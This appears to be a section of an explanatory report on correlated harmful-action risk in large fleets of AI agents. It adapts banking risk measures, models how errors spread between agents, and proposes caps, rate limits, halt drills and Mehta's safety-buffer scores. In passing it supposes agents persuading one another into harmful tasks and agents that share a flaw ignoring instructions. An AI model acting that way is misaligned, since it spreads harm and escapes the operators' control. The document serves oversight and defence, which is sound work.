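Let φ₀ be an agent's probability of a harmful action in a normal period, and φ its probability during a common shock. A share g of the fleet is exposed to the shock, and prevention removes a share c of the increase from φ₀ to φ. The average probability across the fleet during a shock is then

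φ₀ + g(φ − φ₀)(1 − c).

As before, q is the probability of the shock and s is the worst share of periods that expected shortfall (ES) averages, with q no larger than s. If each harmful action has size θ, the ES per agent approaches

F = θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c)q/s.

The formula includes neither the number of agents nor the quality of detection. The illustrative values here are θ = 1, φ₀ = 0.1%, φ = 50%, q = 0.05% and the 99.9% ES, so s = 0.1%. With the whole fleet exposed and no prevention, F = 0.001 + 0.499 × 0.5, or about 25%.

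| Case | Floor | Failures in a fleet of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet exposed, no prevention | 25% | 2,505 |
| Half the fleet exposed | 12.6% | 1,258 |
| Whole fleet exposed, 90% effective prevention | 2.6% | 260 |
| Half exposed, 90% effective prevention | 1.3% | 135 |

With 100,000 agents, the percentages stay the same and the number of failures rises tenfold. The 25% is an average over the worst periods, only half of which contain a shock. A shock would cause about 5,000 failures in the fleet of 10,000, so an operator that prepared for only 2,505 would be ready for only about half of them.

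In a simulation with different inputs, Nagaraj and Lee found that stronger review left the floor unchanged. This result checks their algebra but is weak evidence about real review, because they assumed in the simulation that review comes too late.

The result also depends on these conditions:

- **The shock's probability.** If q is 0.1% instead of 0.05%, the floor doubles to 50%. As shown earlier, an operator would need thousands of different test conditions to tell these values apart.
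- **Prevention during a shock.** A filter that stops 90% of harmful actions in tests might stop only 50% when the shock also affects the filter. The floor would then be 12.6%, not 2.6%.
- **A fixed exposed share.** If agents can persuade one another to take on a harmful task, the exposed share grows. Suppose 5% are exposed at first and each exposed agent draws in 0.8 others on average. The share rises to about 17%, and the floor from 1.3% to 4.4%. If each draws in two others, about 81% of the fleet becomes exposed.

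Removing a permission is the most reliable way to prevent an action because it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. An agent without permission to delete a production database can't delete it, even during a shock. If agents need to delete records, the operator can make deletion reversible by having the storage system keep every deleted record for 30 days where the agents can't access it.

### How far a mistake spreads

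A mistake that starts with one agent can also spread through a fleet. The branching ratio b is the average number of other agents that each failing agent passes the mistake to. It was about two in the earlier test group of 100.

Nagaraj and Lee use a standard result from the study of epidemics, in which the outcome changes sharply at b = 1. Below 1, the mistake dies out. With b = 0.8, it reaches about five agents on average, however large the fleet. Above 1, it can spread to a share S of the whole fleet, where

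S = 1 − e^(−bS).

In the equation, an agent escapes only if no affected agent passes it the mistake. For b = 2, S is about 80%, or 8,000 agents in a fleet of 10,000. About one mistake in five still dies out early because the first few agents happen not to pass it on.

If the fleet is divided into ten segments of 1,000 agents, with no contact between segments, a mistake that starts in one segment can reach 80% of it. That is 800 agents, or 8% of the fleet. Much smaller segments can stop the spread altogether, as in the earlier group of 20.

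The 8% figure assumes that the mistake starts in only one segment. If all ten segments read the same instruction file, a wrong line in it can start the mistake in all of them at once, and the total returns to 80%. Segments therefore protect against a mistake made by one agent alone, but give little protection against a common factor.

The segments also have to block every route a mistake can take. If an operator separates agents' logins and tools but still lets them all message each other, a mistake can spread across the fleet whenever messages alone have a branching ratio above 1, however many technical segments there are. Two routes with ratios below 1 can also combine to exceed 1. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, ratios of 0.8 through shared systems and 0.4 through messages add up to 1.2, and the mistake spreads to 31% of the fleet. This assumes that an agent persuaded by a message can pass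 the mistake on by both routes. If it can only forward the message, the branching ratio stays below 1 on each route and the mistake dies out.

The formula assumes a large fleet with randomly placed links. Real fleets often have hubs, such as one agent that assigns work to hundreds of others, and a hub can spread a mistake even when the average agent has few links. The operator should therefore test the actual network rather than rely on an average of 0.9 as proof of safety.

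### Limits an operator can set and check

An operator can turn these results into limits that need no estimate of correlation. The numbers below are examples for a fleet of 10,000:

| Limit | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per model version | At most 2,500 | Count running instances by version |
| Staged release | 100 agents for a week, then 1,000, then the rest | Compare the release log with the plan |
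| Shared permissions | At most 500 agents can delete records, and no more than 50 share a login | Read the access-control records |
| Irreversible actions | At most 100 deletions an hour across the fleet | Try to exceed the limit in a drill |
| Time to halt | Ten minutes, even during an outage | Run unannounced drills |

The limit on instances per version resembles a large-exposure limit, which counts connected borrowers as one, and it needs a similar rule. Two versions of one model probably share many flaws, so an operator that splits its fleet between them should count them as one exposure unless tests show otherwise.

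Staged release works only for faults that appear quickly. If a fault makes agents fail on their first day, a first stage of 100 agents limits the damage to those 100. If the fault's trigger occurs about once a year, it has only about a 2% chance of occurring during a one-week stage, so the whole fleet will probably be exposed when it does.

The time span a rate limit covers affects how much damage agents can do before anyone halts them. A limit of 100 deletions an hour lets agents make all 100 in one minute. If the count resets on the hour, agents that make 100 deletions just before the reset can make another 100 just after it. A limit of two in any one-minute span allows about 20 deletions in ten minutes, though it may delay legitimate work. An ordinary program outside the agents' control should enforce the limit, because agents that share a flaw may all ignore an instruction.

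A company can derive a cap from the largest loss it could tolerate. Suppose its agents issue customer refunds and it could tolerate a loss of $2 million:

1. Find the most harm one agent can do before a halt. Each agent can issue 12 refunds an hour of up to $500 each, and the company needs 20 minutes to halt the fleet. That allows four refunds, or $2,000.
2. Assume that every exposed agent does this much harm.
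3. Divide the tolerable loss by the harm per agent. The cap is $2,000,000 ÷ $2,000 = 1,000 agents with permission to issue refunds.

The calculation uses no failure probability or correlation, so misestimating either cannot make the cap too loose. It still depends on the halt time and the per-agent limits. If the halt takes an hour, 1,000 agents can lose $6 million.

This protection reduces the number of agents an operator can run. In the running example, the one-factor formula's worst case is 4.7% of agents. An operator that trusted the formula could run about 21,000 agents for the same $2 million.

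A limit on the shared payment system can recover much of that capacity. The company could cap the whole fleet at 4,000 refunds in any 20 minutes. At $500 each, this also limits the loss to $2 million. If 10,000 agents normally issue one refund an hour each, they need about 3,300 in 20 minutes, so they can all keep working. When an action has to pass through one system, limiting it there is usually better than limiting the number of agents.

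Caps can create the same bad incentive as the leverage ratio. A manager who may run only 1,000 agents might raise each one's refund limit from $500 to $5,000. The fleet would still be within its cap, but the possible loss would rise to $20 million. Any change in an agent's powers should therefore trigger a new calculation of the possible loss.

The 72.5% in the output floor doesn't transfer to fleets. In banking, the standard and modelled figures are usually of similar size. For 2,000 exposed agents, the formula above gives a worst case of about 95 failures, while the simplest standard method counts all 2,000 as failing. A 72.5% floor would then require the operator to plan for 1,450 failures, so the model would hardly affect the result. The operator could choose a lower percentage, but no data yet support any particular one.

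### Several models and redundant agents

Splitting a fleet between different models reduces the largest possible failure, but it may do less for the average of the worst cases. In the floor example, exposing only half the fleet cut the floor from 25% to 12.6%, but that assumed the other half faced no shock. If the other half runs on a second model with an equally rare but independent shock, there are twice as many shock periods, but each shock hits a quarter of the fleet instead of half. The 99.9% ES is then still about 25%, though the smaller shocks help a company that could survive 2,500 failures but not 5,000. As described earlier, different models also make many of the same mistakes, so their shocks may not be independent.

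Redundancy means using several agents for the same decision. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a system that reads official web pages and lists the hazards of chemicals. Three models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and a program kept every hazard statement that a majority reported.

| System | Failed runs | Estimated failure rate |
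|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, but it did not clearly beat the best model alone, because two weak models can outvote a good one. The fairest comparison for a redundant system is with its best member, since an operator could use that member alone.

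The program that combines the answers can also fail. If it fails with probability v, and the agents produce a wrong majority with probability w, the whole system fails with probability

v + (1 − v)w.

Adding more agents cannot bring this below v. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the program failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

The vote's only failure came during a service error. Gemini's answer was missing, so the other two models had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard. A fleet can lose redundancy in the same way when an outage removes one of the checking models while creating unusual conditions for the rest.

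Nine substances are too few to show how often the models fail together. Gemini's failures all came from one substance, and Qwen failed on three others. If the models had failed on one and three substances at random, their failures would have had no substance in common more than half the time. The models were also tested on a reading task, so the failure rates do not apply to destructive actions.

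For an irreversible action, an operator can require approval from every model instead of a majority. Suppose three models independently approve a harmful deletion 1%, 10% and 40% of the time. A majority would approve it 4.4% of the time, which is worse than using the best model alone. All three would approve it 0.04% of the time. Requiring unanimity will block more legitimate deletions, and the gain shrinks if the models share a blind spot, as the beta factor showed for reviewers.

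### Mehta's safety buffers

Mehta proposes applying Basel-style buffers to the systems that AI developers run internally. The buffers contain no money. They consist of extra testing, independent audits and limits on a system's access, and three scores determine how much of each a developer needs:

- Effective Compute-at-Risk multiplies the computing power used to train the model by its autonomy and its reach, with autonomy and reach each on a scale from 0 to 1.
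- Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for less if the experts work for the developer or have limited access.
- The Alignment Robustness Score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, from 0 to 1.

In Mehta's hypothetical example, a developer discloses only part of what its model can access. The central estimate of the model's Compute-at-Risk is 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the top tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵, but Mehta uses the upper end of the uncertain range, 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the top tier. The model's 1,680 hours of testing count as only 588 of the required 1,000, and its robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The developer must restrict the model's network access, suspend its ability to change production software until an audit, stop giving it more users or tools, and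 arrange an independent evaluation.

Using the upper end is worth copying because it penalizes the developer for secrecy. To limit gaming, Mehta also proposes standard tables for assigning the scores, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits. But the thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has tested whether a better score means less harm.

The scores are also a poor measure of joint failure. They don't account for correlation, and the number of instances matters only if it changes the model's reach. A regulator could not tell from them whether a developer runs 400 copies or 30,000. Autonomy and reach are scored relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. If every developer doubled its models' reach, the reach scores would not change, even though the possible harm would have grown. Mehta proposes a separate warning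 when the same attack works on models from two or more developers. That would detect a shared weakness but not show how many agents could fail from it at once.

Mehta lists four places where the comparison with banking fails. AI capability does not appear on a balance sheet that an auditor can check. No market continually reprices a developer's risk. AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years. And no institution can rescue the system after a failure, as a central bank can by lending to banks in a crisis.

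He also considers the objection that his scores could give false assurance, because they look as rigorous as bank ratios but rest on layers of estimates. He answers that developers and governments should treat them as measurements to test and correct in a voluntary pilot. That is a reasonable defence of the pilot, but it also means the scores are not ready to be used to limit how many agents a company may run. Until they are, a regulator could ask for figures that an auditor can check directly, such as how many instances run on each model version and how many of them can take each kind of irreversible action.
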